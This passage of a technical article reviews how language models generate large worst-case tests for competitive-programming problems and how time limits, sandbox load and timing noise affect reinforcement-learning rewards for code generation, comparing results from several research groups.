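| Second half mirrors the first, as in "abccba" | 50,000 | 2.5 billion |

Emptying either constructed string takes 50,000 deletions, but the program makes all of them in one round when the pairs are side by side. In the mirrored string, if neighbors within each half differ, only the two middle letters match at a time, so each round deletes one pair. At 10⁹ letters a second, the program takes 2.5 seconds to empty the mirrored string, so whether it times out still depends on the limit.

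Klear-CodeTest, by Fu, Yang and colleagues, also prompts the model for inputs that are the worst case for a brute-force solution, and AutoCode, another test-writing system, adds inputs designed to cause timeouts. CodeHacker, by Shi and colleagues, starts from a specific submission and has the model write tests to make that program fail.

### A generator step by step

GPT-4o wrote the following generator for the falling-heights problem. It sets the number of squares to 100,000, the largest value allowed, and lists heights counting down from 10⁹ to 999,900,001, all within the permitted range of 1 to 10⁹. It then prints the number of squares on one line and the heights on the next.

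He and colleagues pass each input to a validator, a program that the model wrote to check the constraints in the problem statement. They run up to eight human solutions on each valid input and trust the outputs if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For the falling row, the correct output is 99,999 moves.

The model wrote two other targeted generators for this problem, one for rising heights and one for alternating heights. Only the row of falling heights defeats the program that starts a new scan from every square.

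| Row of 100,000 heights | Comparisons by the slow program |
|---|---|
| Random | about 170,000 |
| Rising | about 100,000 |
| Alternating between 10⁹ and 1 | about 150,000 |
| Falling | about 5 billion |

He and colleagues run each targeted generator ten times. These three use no random numbers, so each produces the same file every time.

The model can also write a worst-case test for the wrong algorithm. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it chose consecutive Fibonacci numbers, the worst case for Euclid's algorithm of repeated division. But below 10⁹ they require only about 40 divisions, far too few to time. They are also close to the best case for a slow program that subtracts repeatedly instead of dividing, which needs only about 40 steps on them but almost a billion on 10⁹ and 1.

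The expected output of a large test normally has to come from a fast, correct program. He and colleagues also tried a method for problems without such a program. The model writes a brute-force solution, which computes the expected outputs for ten small inputs. The model also writes one input of maximum size, which tests only speed, so a program passes if it prints anything before the time limit.

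This method was compared with AceCoder, in which a model writes both inputs and outputs directly, on 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each. Of the incorrect programs, 32.5% passed AceCoder's tests and 17.7% passed the new ones. One problem asks for the most expensive permitted combination of a main dish and a side dish, with up to 100,000 of each. AceCoder's largest test had five of each, so a program that tried every pair checked 25 combinations instead of 10 billion.

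### Sizes set by command

In CodeContests+, a rebuilt version of CodeContests, Wang and colleagues have a language model write one test generator per problem and about 20 commands that run it with different settings. The commands range from small inputs to large ones and cover special patterns. Because the commands set the input size, getting a maximum-size test doesn't depend on chance.

Their worked example is a Codeforces problem about a garden of at most 200 squares. Each square has some flowers, and up to seven contain buildings. The task is to connect all the buildings with paving while destroying as few flowers as possible. The generator takes the number of rows, columns and buildings, and the name of a pattern. It fills the garden with random numbers of flowers, places the buildings according to the pattern, and prints the result. The commands that run it start with a one-square garden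 and include several of the maximum area, such as 10 by 20 and 4 by 50, with seven buildings.

Two of the patterns, "line" and "block", use the same loop in the code, so both place the buildings next to each other along the top row. One command asks for a 20 by 10 garden with a "block" of seven buildings. Those buildings already touch, so the best plan paves no other squares. A program that tries sets of extra squares from the cheapest upward, and stops at the first that works, finishes this maximum-size test immediately. The validator can't catch the mistake because the input is valid. The commands that scatter the buildings should still slow such a program down.

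Running each command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each five times with different random numbers gives 98. The extra runs can expose more wrong output, but they keep the input size and pattern the same, so a program that is fast enough on one run will usually be fast enough on the others.

### Keeping the tests that accepted programs can pass

Chambon and colleagues built DMC-Optim, a dataset that keeps large "optimization" tests separate from correctness tests. A model wrote ten generators for each CodeContests problem, and each generator produced 15 candidate inputs. The team ran human solutions on the candidates and kept only those on which the solutions agreed.

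They also rerun human submissions already judged correct or incorrect, as controls. When a supposedly correct program fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable, for example because it accepts several answers. Chambon and colleagues remove tests on which too many human programs crash or time out, solutions that the other evidence contradicts, and problems with too few correct solutions. This left 2,723 of 12,275 problems. There are 430,215 new tests for correctness and 352,740 for optimization.

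The optimization tests take much longer to run. On the original tests in the training split, 95% of runs finished within 0.145 seconds, while on the optimization tests 95% finished within 1.296 seconds. The 53-millisecond shift between two states of the timing service, mentioned earlier, would be more than a third of the first time but only 4% of the second.

Chambon and colleagues then selected problems on which correct human solutions differ clearly in speed. They averaged each solution's time over the tests and required the spread of these averages to be at least 0.3 times the typical value, using a measure that a few extreme times can't distort. The earlier figures of at most 3.8% with the original tests and 48.2% with the new ones are the shares of problems that met this requirement. Of the problems that met it, 1,302 remained for training and evaluation.

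This requirement suits a reward for speed, but it doesn't measure whether the tests reject slow programs. On the pair-sum problem, most accepted programs pass over the list once or twice, so their times may hardly differ if they use the same language. The problem could then fail the requirement even though a maximum-size test separates all of them from brute force. The share of problems with adequate efficiency tests could therefore be higher or lower than 48.2%.

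### A limit without a slow reference

A large test rejects slow programs only if there is a time limit. He and colleagues give no limit in seconds, and Wang and colleagues give none for the check of their tests. Chambon and colleagues varied the limit between training runs, raising it to 10 seconds in one.

He and colleagues describe a problem that gives a tree of up to 100,000 nodes and up to 100,000 questions about its paths. Their tests correctly rejected three slow programs, but the time limit was so tight that they also rejected the only correct one. He and colleagues suggest shrinking the inputs or using processors closer to the contest website's.

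The Kattis rule would probably have prevented this, and all three groups could have applied it by timing the accepted human solutions they had. Checking that a limit is also short enough to fail slow programs requires programs that the contest website rejected as too slow. Wang and colleagues' submissions are labeled only "correct" or "incorrect", and Chambon and colleagues drew on the same collection, so neither group could easily check whether a program that timed out on Codeforces also timed out on the new tests.

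He and colleagues did have detailed verdicts. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote 163 programs for 38 problems, and 36 of the programs were too slow. The new tests rejected all 36. They also tried SymPrompt, a method that writes tests to execute as many parts of a program as possible, and none of its tests made a brute-force program time out. On the tree problem, its largest test had eight nodes and three questions.

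The percentages they report for this experiment match the following counts:

| Tests | Correct programs accepted, of 75 | Incorrect programs accepted, of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| SymPrompt | 71 | 43 |
| HardTestGen | 68 | 3 |

The generated tests rejected 40 more incorrect programs but also produced three more false negatives. The experiment is small, but it is the most direct evidence from these datasets that generated tests catch slow programs.

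### Do the new tests judge better?

The larger evaluation by He and colleagues covers all kinds of errors. They measure precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that pass. The table shows precision after they add each kind of test, along with TACO's precision and the recall of the full set of tests.

| Programs written by | Short inputs only | Plus random inputs | Plus targeted inputs | TACO | Recall, full set | Recall, TACO |
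|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% | 61.0% | 91.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1% | 73.2% | 81.5% | 70.2% | 95.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 91.2% | 93.2% | 87.8% | 96.5% | 75.4% |
| Humans | 62.7% | 76.8% | 79.1% | 81.5% | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Random inputs, many of them large, account for most of the improvement. Targeted inputs add 14.5 percentage points for the smallest model but only about 2 for GPT-4o and for human programs. Much of the smallest model's gain comes from the second-easiest level of Codeforces problems, where precision rose from 40.7% to 93.3%. Precision didn't improve on AtCoder problems of the same level, so the gain may come from a few Codeforces problems.

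On human-written programs, TACO has slightly higher precision than the full set, although it rejects more than twice as many correct programs. He et al. attribute both the larger gains for small models and the models' timeouts to the same difference in skill. But the ablation can't show how much of any gain comes from catching slow programs, because random inputs also expose wrong output and some targeted inputs test special cases such as an empty tree.

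In He and colleagues' own figures, recall for the 14B model fell from 97.2% with only short inputs to 95.4% with the full set, which contradicts their claim that the added tests never lower recall by more than 1%. The loss is still small compared with the gain in precision.

The Codeforces figures may exaggerate the differences between the sets of tests. Submitting every program to the website would have taken too long, so He and colleagues submitted 5% of the cases in which three sets of tests agreed and 50% of those in which they disagreed. Suppose 1,000 programs pass one of the sets. The three sets agree on 900 of these, of which 95% are correct, and disagree on the other 100, of which half are correct. The true precision would be 90.5%, but the submitted sample would give about 71%. Weighting the results would correct this, but their description of the procedure doesn't mention it.

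Wang and colleagues report the true positive rate (recall) and the true negative rate, the share of incorrect programs that the tests reject. Unlike precision, these rates don't depend on how many programs are correct. Suppose tests accept 90% of correct programs and reject 90% of incorrect ones. With 100 programs of each kind, 90 correct and 10 incorrect ones pass, so precision is 90%. If a weak model writes 5 correct programs and 95 incorrect ones, on average 4.5 correct and 9.5 incorrect ones pass, and precision falls to 32%. This is one reason precision is so much lower for small models and hard problems.

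Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each. They calculated both rates for every problem but didn't publish overall rates. Almost twice as many problems had high values for both rates with the version that has 98 tests per problem as with the original CodeContests tests. The version with 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as the original, still had over 80% more such problems than the original.

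Most of this improvement probably has little to do with speed. On more than 4,000 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid inputs and to missing checker programs for problems with several right answers. They fixed both faults, so a problem could move from useless to good without any larger inputs.

### Do models trained on the new tests write better programs?

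He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. They evaluated both versions on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten is.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
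| Trained with the new tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

Pass@1 improved by 0.94 percentage points over the untrained model, or about one problem out of 105. Pass@10 improved more, with 68 problems solved compared with 60 for TACO and 59 before training. Each result comes from a single training run, at its best checkpoint within 100 steps.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests how large the noise might be. He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own answers to 4,989 problems. Training on only incorrect answers gave a pass@1 of 34.00%, and training on randomly chosen answers gave 32.75%. Training on incorrect answers is unlikely to work better than training on a mixture, so a difference of about one point could easily be chance.

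Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model once on the original tests and once on the new ones, and averaged its results on LiveCodeBench over 15 attempts per problem. The new tests raised pass@1 from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These gains are small, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the efficiency tests, because both groups changed the correctness tests as well as the large ones. He and colleagues also replaced TACO's exact comparison of outputs with more tolerant checks, and Wang and colleagues removed tests that rejected nearly every correct program. A model earns no reward on a problem with such tests, whatever algorithm it uses. LiveCodeBench is also poorly suited to measuring the effect because its tests are short.

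Chambon and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of large tests. They trained each of three models with the original tests, with more correctness tests, and with those same correctness tests plus the optimization tests. Every run used an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. The table gives three measures: pass@1 on the DMC-Optim test problems, the share of programs that were both correct and as fast as the faster half of human solutions, and pass@1 on LiveCodeBench. CWM is a code model from Meta.

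| Model | Training tests | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 43.5% | 18.0% | 44.2% |
| | More correctness tests | 46.7% | 19.8% | 42.6% |
| | Plus optimization tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original | 54.8% | 21.1% | 52.7% |
| | More correctness tests | 56.4% | 24.6% | 50.7% |
| | Plus optimization tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 51.9% |
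| CWM 32B | Original | 69.8% | 30.7% | 56.4% |
| | More correctness tests | 71.5% | 35.5% | 55.3% |
| | Plus optimization tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 55.2% |

Adding the optimization tests changed the share of correct and fast programs by less than a point for Qwen 2.5 7B and CWM. Chambon and colleagues estimate from repeated runs that two single runs can differ by about 2 points by chance. Qwen 2.5 32B gained 4.1 points, but it gained 1.9 in a run that only raised the time limit to 10 seconds, which leaves 2.2 points for the optimization tests.

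On LiveCodeBench, all three models scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower with the additional tests than with the original ones. These drops are about as large as the gains reported on the same benchmark by He and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Chambon and colleagues estimate that the choice of test problems alone creates an uncertainty of around 4 points, so none of these changes is strong evidence about whether the tests help.

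The large tests may still have had an effect that these measures miss. A pass-or-fail reward only requires a program to finish within the limit, while the faster-half measure compares it with other programs that also finished. If a model replaced a quadratic algorithm with a slightly inefficient version of the intended one, its program would pass but still be in the slower half. None of these comparisons uses a more direct measure, which would be the share of a model's programs that a contest website rejects as too slow, before and after training.

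### What the tests cost

Writing the tests is cheap. He et al. paid OpenAI an average of $0.23 per problem, or about $6,000 for the 26,600 problems in their dataset. The method failed on 18% of the problems they tried it on, most often because all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong.

Precision also depends on which model writes the tests. On 500 AtCoder problems, precision at the hardest level was 84% with GPT-4o, 93% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 77% with Qwen3-Coder, which anyone can download.

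Checking the tests takes far more computation. Wang and colleagues ran each submission on an average of about 200 tests, for a total of more than 300 million program runs, on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores and 70 terabytes of memory. They used 17,000 of those cores to execute the programs, in 8,500 pairs that each ran one program at a time, so each pair handled about 35,000 runs. That takes about an hour if the average run lasts a tenth of a second and almost ten hours if it lasts a second.

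Every program the model writes during training has to be tested. He and colleagues use an average of 39 tests per problem and stop at the first failure, so judging one program takes about 5.1 seconds of processor time. Each training step has 32 problems with 32 attempts at each, which takes about 87 minutes of processor time, or less than a minute and a half on 64 cores. They call this negligible next to the time the model needs to write the programs and update its weights. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, say that judging can take about as much computation as the weight updates. To save time, they generate the test files in advance instead of running the generators during training.

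Chambon and colleagues found that, compared with the original tests, the optimization tests lengthened the stage in which the model writes and tests programs by about 15% and the whole training run by about 25%. A run for the 7B model occupies eight machines for about a day, so the large tests add five or six hours on all eight.

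## Why do correct programs time out during training?

Larger tests bring correct programs, as well as slow ones, closer to the time limit. On the 1,000 problems that Chambon and colleagues used for training, human solutions needed more than a second on 0.42% of the original tests and 6.87% of the new optimization tests. Contest judges allow for this by timing reference solutions on an idle machine and leaving a margin. In training, the limit was often set on a different machine, and the programs often run on computers busy with other work.

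### A limit from another machine or another language

Datasets that include a time limit usually copy it from the contest website, which set it for its own processors. Suppose the limit is 2 seconds and a correct program takes 0.9 seconds on the contest machine. If the training machine is 2.5 times slower, the program takes 2.25 seconds and fails every time. The Kattis rule sets the limit to at least twice the running time of the slowest accepted reference solution, so the reference solutions should still pass on a processor up to twice as slow. On an even slower processor, the judges' own solutions may fail. If every correct program is too slow on the training machine, the model can't earn a reward on the problem.

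A limit meant for C++ has a similar effect when the model writes Python. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10⁹ steps a second for C++ and 10⁷ for Python, an algorithm that takes 0.05 seconds in C++ takes 5 seconds in Python and fails under a 2-second limit.

A contest may need one limit for several languages, but a training run in which the model writes only Python can use a longer one, because Python slows inefficient programs down too. On a list of 100,000 items, a quadratic Python program takes about 5 × 10⁹ steps, or 500 seconds, so a 20-second limit easily separates it from the intended algorithm. But to choose that limit, the trainers need reference solutions in Python, and many problems may not have any.

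In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), the limit depends on how long a reference solution takes:

limit = 3 × reference time, but at least 10 seconds and at most 30

Problems without a reference solution get a 10-second limit, and so do problems whose reference runs in under 3.3 seconds, so this minimum probably decides the limit for most contest problems. If the reference takes 0.5 seconds, a program can be 20 times slower and still pass, which covers most differences in hardware and some of the gap between C++ and Python. But the slow program for the falling-heights problem would also pass in C++, because the roughly 5 billion comparisons it makes on its worst test take about 5 seconds.

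### Competing for the same cores

The simplest way to check programs is to run them on the computers that train the model. Prime, a setup mentioned in the documentation of verl, an open library for reinforcement learning, runs generated code in local processes. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scheduling reward computation, warns that sharing machines can make programs compete with training for resources.

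The competition comes in bursts, because a program can be checked only after the model finishes writing it. Zhu and colleagues recorded the requests during a run that trained a model to write code for graphics processors, with 2,048 attempts per step. Requests peaked at more than 180 in ten seconds, but for roughly half of each step none arrived. Training on contest problems should show a similar pattern.

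Correct programs can also time out because the sandbox runs too many at once. nano-verl's *Sandbox Fusion Example* lets the training script send up to 256 requests at a time to Sandbox Fusion, an open service for running code. If the service has 64 cores and runs all 256 programs at once, each program gets about a quarter of a core. A program that needs 0.8 seconds of CPU time then takes about 3.2 seconds of wall-clock time, so it fails a 2-second wall-clock limit that it would pass when the service is quiet. The right number of simultaneous requests depends on the number of cores, so a number copied from an example can easily be too high.

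The problem also affects benchmark scores. f14-bertolotti, a contributor to the evaluation toolkit OpenCompass, found that the toolkit's LiveCodeBench test often hit a 3-second timeout when run with the default number of parallel processes. The contributor raised the timeout to 30 seconds and noted that some tests that had failed before might then pass. Two teams that test the same model on different machines could therefore report different scores.

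Chambon and colleagues measured the effect of extra load by running the same 724 timing jobs on a training machine several times, adding more background work each time.

| Added load, relative to the machine's processor capacity | Jobs that did not finish | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 41% |
| 50% | 485 | 67% |
| 100% | 531 | 73% |
| 200% | 613 | 85% |

Two in five jobs failed even without added load, so this local setup had other problems, including programs that ran out of memory. But the share of failures doubled as the load rose, with the same programs and tests.

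### What the timer includes

Some checkers apply one time limit to all of a problem's tests together. CCFlows' *testing_utils_codeforces.py*, a test runner for Codeforces problems, wraps its testing code in a global timeout that defaults to 6000. If the unit is seconds, that is 100 minutes, and few correct programs would reach it.

A shorter limit on total running time is more likely to reject correct programs. Chambon and colleagues' training problems have about 119 optimization tests each, and human solutions average 0.334 seconds per test, so a program of average speed needs about 40 seconds to run them all. A total limit of 30 seconds would reject it even if no single test took longer than half a second. ICPC avoids this by applying the limit to each test separately. Under a total limit, every added test leaves less time for the others. This mainly affects correct programs, because a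 checker that stops at the first failure doesn't run the remaining tests for a wrong one.

The timer may also count work done before the program starts. Zhu and colleagues list the steps for checking a contest program: extract the code from the model's answer, compile it if the language requires that, fetch the tests from remote storage, and run the program on them. A timer around the whole request counts all of these steps.

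Python checkers commonly start a new process for each program and kill it if it is still running one second after the time limit. Within that time, the process also has to create a temporary folder and disable dangerous functions. On a busy machine, this setup can take longer than the extra second, and the checker then records a timeout for a program that was still within its limit.

Creating the sandbox also takes time. Thinking Machines, an AI company, publishes a recipe for training on code that can use Modal, a cloud service. By default, the recipe runs up to 32 sandboxes at once and creates at most 4 per second. If 32 programs arrive together and the clock starts when the request is sent, the last one loses about 8 seconds before it starts running.

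Default limits vary widely. A draft change to the documentation of NeMo RL, Nvidia's library for reinforcement learning, shows an optional limit of 1 second of wall-clock time per step. An older guide from verl uses 30 seconds per call for a tool that lets the model run code while it works on a problem. That tool is no longer part of verl. Users who don't change such defaults may apply a limit unrelated to the problem.

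### Local timing against isolated timing

Chambon and colleagues tested whether timings from the training machines were reliable. Outside training, they reran unchanged programs 425 times across 23 problems. For each rerun, they ranked the program's speed among human solutions on every test and averaged the ranks. The gap between a problem's best and worst rerun averaged 41.2 percentage points, the figure mentioned earlier, and reached 73.7 points for one problem.

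This gap grows with the number of reruns, about 18 per problem here, so two individual reruns usually differ by less. The standard deviation was 11 points, so if the errors were roughly normal, two reruns would differ by about 12 points on average. That is still enough to move a program from the fastest 30% of solutions to the middle of the ranking.

Chambon and colleagues used a separate service that gives each program its own processor cores, 1 GB of memory and at most 10 seconds per test. With this service, the standard deviation of the same measure was 2.1 points.

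If the local machines were slower or faster by a constant factor, a formula could convert their times. Chambon and colleagues tried four kinds of formula on 36,660 pairs of local and isolated times, testing each on a problem left out of the fit. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. All four scores were negative, from −0.06 to −0.36, so the formulas predicted worse than guessing the average.

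Local times were sometimes shorter than those on the isolated service. Under a limit of 0.1 seconds, 17.9% of the programs from one 32-billion-parameter model passed on the local machines, compared with 0.84% on the service. Part of this gap is probably due to how time was measured, because the local timer left out start-up time, while the service has a fixed overhead of tens of milliseconds. A limit chosen on the service would be too loose for most local runs but too tight for the ones that stall.

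Chambon and colleagues also tried to train with local timing. Of eight runs planned for 5,000 steps, only the one without optimization tests finished. The other seven crashed on every attempt and got no further than step 1,620, mainly because the programs used up memory that the model needed. Chambon and colleagues concede that running fewer programs at once, or adding memory, would probably have prevented some of the crashes. The experiment is therefore evidence against running heavy tests on the training machines at this scale, but it is little evidence against checking short tests locally with a generous limit.

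### What a random rejection does to learning

Suppose eight attempts at a problem all contain the same correct program. They all receive a reward of 1, so the model rightly learns nothing from them. If the machine stalls during one check and that copy times out, GRPO gives the seven accepted copies an advantage of +0.38 each and the rejected copy −2.65. In a group of 32 with one rejection, the rejected copy gets −5.57. The more reliably a model solves a problem, the more GRPO penalizes a single false rejection, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when nearly all rewards are equal.

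Chambon and colleagues leave out that division, partly because a single timing fluctuation could otherwise have too much effect. Without it, and with rewards of 0 and 1, the rejected copy in the group of 32 scores −0.97.

Correct programs that run longer are more likely to be rejected. Suppose the limit is 2 seconds and the machine runs at half speed during 20% of checks. A program that normally takes 0.3 seconds always passes, while one that normally takes 1.2 seconds fails whenever the machine is slow. These errors therefore push learning toward faster programs. If every correct program faced the same risk, the errors would roughly cancel out over many steps and only slow learning down.

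This can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the model can use a fast method that gives the right output on 70% of attempts, or a more careful method that takes 1.2 seconds and is right on 80%. On a quiet machine, the careful method gets more reward. With the slowdowns, its average reward falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, below the fast method's 0.70, so training favors the less reliable method. Some pressure toward faster code might be intended in a reward for speed, but here its strength depends on how busy the machine is.

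The number of tests matters too. Suppose the system fails to return a result for a fraction f of tests, whatever the program, and treats each failure as a timeout. A correct program with n tests then loses its reward with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Failures per test | 10 tests | 30 tests | 150 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 45.5% | 95.2% |

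A timeout doesn't change the reward for a wrong program, which would have received none anyway. Timeouts therefore cause grading errors only for correct programs, most often on the problems with the most thorough tests.

Such failures were rare on the isolated service but came in bursts. Chambon and colleagues followed 13 training runs, in which the service failed to return a clear result for about 0.1% of attempts or fewer on average. During the worst burst, it settled only 54% of attempts by itself, and the timeout rate reached 14%. The average reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.02, compared with 0.34 for the whole run. At the worst moment, the service was still responding, but with results the system couldn't interpret. The log therefore contained no outright infrastructure errors, and monitoring only the error count would not have revealed the problem.

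### Recalibrating, and dropping tests

The most direct remedy is to time reference solutions on the training machines and reset the limit from those times, as contest judges do on their own machines. This corrects for a slower processor and, if the reference solutions are in Python, for Python's slower speed. But it requires reference solutions for every problem, and the new limits are accurate only while the machines stay in the same condition.

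Chambon and colleagues had to recalibrate even on their isolated service, because they compared new programs with human solutions that they had timed earlier. They fitted a line to about 26.7 million pairs of stored and new times from 33 problems:

new time = 0.63 × stored time + 0.053 seconds

A program with a stored time of 1 second now took about 0.68 seconds, while one with a stored time of 0.05 seconds took about 0.08 seconds. The service had become faster on long runs and slower on short ones, so no single multiplier would have worked.

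This line produced the rise in rank correlation from 0.54 to 0.96 mentioned earlier. Since a rising line never changes the order of the stored times, the gain must come from placing newly timed programs more accurately among the human ones. Some bias remained. The test programs ranked at the 48th percentile on average (lower is faster) when all times were measured afresh, at the 68th with uncorrected stored times and at the 39th with corrected ones. When Chambon and colleagues later refitted the line, the slope had barely changed, but the fixed shift had fallen from 53 to 38 milliseconds. They recommend refitting after changing machines, upgrading the sandbox or any lasting change in its speed.

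Trainers can also run the reference solutions once and drop every test on which too many of them time out. On one problem in Chambon and colleagues' dataset, the newly generated tests were so demanding that only 2 of 17 correct solutions still passed. Dropping such tests protects correct programs, but it may also remove the tests that brute-force programs fail. In their sample, filtering let some incorrect solutions pass again.

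### Longer limits and retries

A longer time limit prevents most delays from causing timeouts, without any need to measure them. Chambon and colleagues trained three models with added correctness tests, once with their usual limit and once with a 10-second limit. With the longer limit, the share of correct programs rose from 56.4% to 59.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, but fell by 0.3 percentage points for the 7B version and by 0.4 for CWM. Only the 32B model's change exceeds the usual noise between runs, so the evidence that longer limits help is weak.

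Longer limits also make checking take more processor time. If a quarter of the 1,024 attempts per step in He and colleagues' training each got stuck on one test, they would use 512 seconds of processor time with a 2-second limit and 2,560 seconds with a 10-second limit. On 64 cores, that is 8 seconds per step compared with 40. The larger problem is accuracy, because a longer limit accepts more slow programs unless the tests also get larger.

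Retries take less compute, since only failed checks run again, and they help with brief faults. But they also give a program slightly over the limit more chances to pass, as in a contest. If the model keeps learning while checks run, a reward that arrives after several retries applies to an earlier version of the model. Chambon and colleagues therefore retry immediately and only briefly.

If the service still returns no result, they run the program on the training machine. For correctness tests, they accept the local result, because a program that finishes locally in a fraction of a second would almost certainly finish within the service's 10 seconds. For optimization tests, they record a local pass as a 10-second timeout. In their main runs, this timeout lowers the program's speed score but doesn't make the program count as incorrect.

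### Separate machines and instruction counts

Running the programs on a separate cluster keeps them from competing with training for processors, though they can still compete with each other if the cluster runs more programs than it has cores. Such a cluster is also expensive, and much of its capacity would sit idle between bursts of checking. Zhu and colleagues report that for the most CPU-heavy training tasks, checking alone can occupy hundreds of thousands of CPUs, at a cost comparable to that of the training itself.

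DistRS shares one cluster among several training runs. A training step can't start until the last result of its batch has arrived, so the system postpones checks that aren't urgent. This cut CPU use by a factor of up to 2.16 with little delay to training. Postponed programs wait in a queue, so correct ones may time out unless the clock starts when the program does.

Counting instructions, as the Polish Olympiad does, would give nearly the same result on a busy machine as on a quiet one. None of the training systems described here does this. Chambon and colleagues object that instruction counts differ from running time. That matters more for rewarding speed than for rejecting a quadratic program. Rented cloud machines often don't give programs access to the processor's counters, and Python would still need its own limit, because the count includes the interpreter's work.

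### Leaving failures out of the update

Instead of giving an affected program no reward, trainers could remove it from the update. Chambon and colleagues calculated the effect of discarding every attempt with at least one failed check. With 80 tests per problem, a failure rate of 0.5% per test would discard 33% of attempts, and a rate of 2% would discard 80%. Problems with many tests would lose the most attempts, so the model would train more on problems with few tests.

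Trainers can skip only the failed test and keep the attempt, but this rewards a wrong program if only the skipped test would have caught it. They could also pause during a bad period or return to an earlier version of the model. Chambon and colleagues did neither, because the model may already have learned from the bad rewards by the time anyone notices the problem, and going back wastes the computation done since the earlier version.

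All of these exclusions depend on recognizing that the system was at fault. This is easy when a result is missing. But when a busy machine delays a correct program past the limit, the checker returns the same TLE verdict that it gives a brute-force solution, and the program stays in the update with a reward of 0.

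## Should speed earn graded reward instead of a pass or a fail?

Under a 10-second limit, a correct program that takes 0.1 seconds earns the same reward as one that takes 9 seconds. Trainers who want faster programs can tighten the limit or make the reward depend on running time.

A pass-or-fail time limit is simple and matches the problem statement, which only requires a program to finish in time. It also tolerates timing noise as long as programs finish well within the limit, whereas a reward that rises with speed changes with every timing error. Even if every attempt in a group contains the same program, graded scores differ slightly by chance, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can make those differences as large as the one between a real pass and a real fail.

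The case for grading is that a pass-or-fail reward gives a model nothing extra for speeding up a program that already passes. Chambon and colleagues cite their earlier benchmark BigO(Bench), on which Qwen3-32B wrote a correct program 70.0% of the time, but a correct program in the best complexity class (the slowest-growing big O) only 43.5% of the time. Larger tests might close part of that gap without graded reward.

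A time limit also can't rank two programs unless it falls between their times. Chambon and colleagues simulated two correct programs, one about 20% slower than the other, on 35 short tests with a random delay added to each measurement. Wherever they set the limit, it identified the faster program little better than guessing. Counting the tests on which each program was faster did clearly better. Contest limits aren't meant to detect a 20% difference, so this matters only to trainers who want to reward differences that small.

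### Before, during or after the run

Chambon and colleagues sort speed rewards by where speed enters the process.

The choice of tests can set a speed requirement before the program runs. One setup keeps only the large tests that human solutions finish in under 2 seconds on average. A program meets the requirement if it times out on no more than 10% of these tests.

Speed can affect the reward during the run, through time limits. The simplest version applies one limit, such as 0.5 seconds, to every test. Another sets a separate limit for each test based on human times, such as the time met by the fastest 30% of solutions. This is harsher than it sounds, because a program has to be among the fastest on every test. If a very good program meets its limit on 99% of tests, and the misses are independent, it meets all the limits on a 119-test problem only about 30% of the time.

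A more lenient version ranks the human solutions by overall speed, keeps the fastest 80%, and sets each test's limit to the slowest time among them, so all of them pass every test. This resembles the Kattis rule with a safety factor of 1, applied to each test separately after discarding the slowest fifth of the accepted solutions.

The trainer can also score speed after the run. The program runs on every test under the service's 10-second cap, and the trainer ranks its time on each test among the human times and averages the ranks. The reward depends on that average, either through a cutoff such as the top 30% or on a sliding scale. Chambon and colleagues chose averaged ranks after comparing 17 ways of combining the times. A program's score varied by about 3 percentile points across repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions differed by 47 points.

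### A score for correct and fast programs

Chambon and colleagues compare these rewards by scoring every trained model in the same way. A program counts at the 30% level only if it is correct and ranks among the fastest 30% of human solutions to the problem. They average its ranks over the tests, as above, and compare that average with the human solutions' averages.

Suppose a program ranks at 20%, 30% and 40% on three tests, for an average of 30%. Few human solutions are fast on every test, so perhaps only 3 of 20 have a lower average. The program then ranks at about 15% overall, which meets the 50% and 30% levels but not the 10% level.

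At the 100% level, a program must pass all the correctness tests and must not crash or print wrong output on the large tests, but it is allowed to time out on them. The "correct" column in the tables below can therefore include brute-force programs that a contest would reject.

### What the rewards achieved

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 training steps. The raw-runtime rewards paid correct programs more the shorter their average time.

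| Reward | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, pass or fail | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Original tests, raw runtime | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Large tests, pass or fail | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Large tests, raw runtime | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Large tests that humans finish in under 2 s | 46.9% | 29.2% | 17.4% |
| Limit of 2 s per test | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
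| Limit of 0.5 s per test | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| Limits from the best 80% of human solutions | 45.0% | 29.3% | 17.7% |
| Average rank in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

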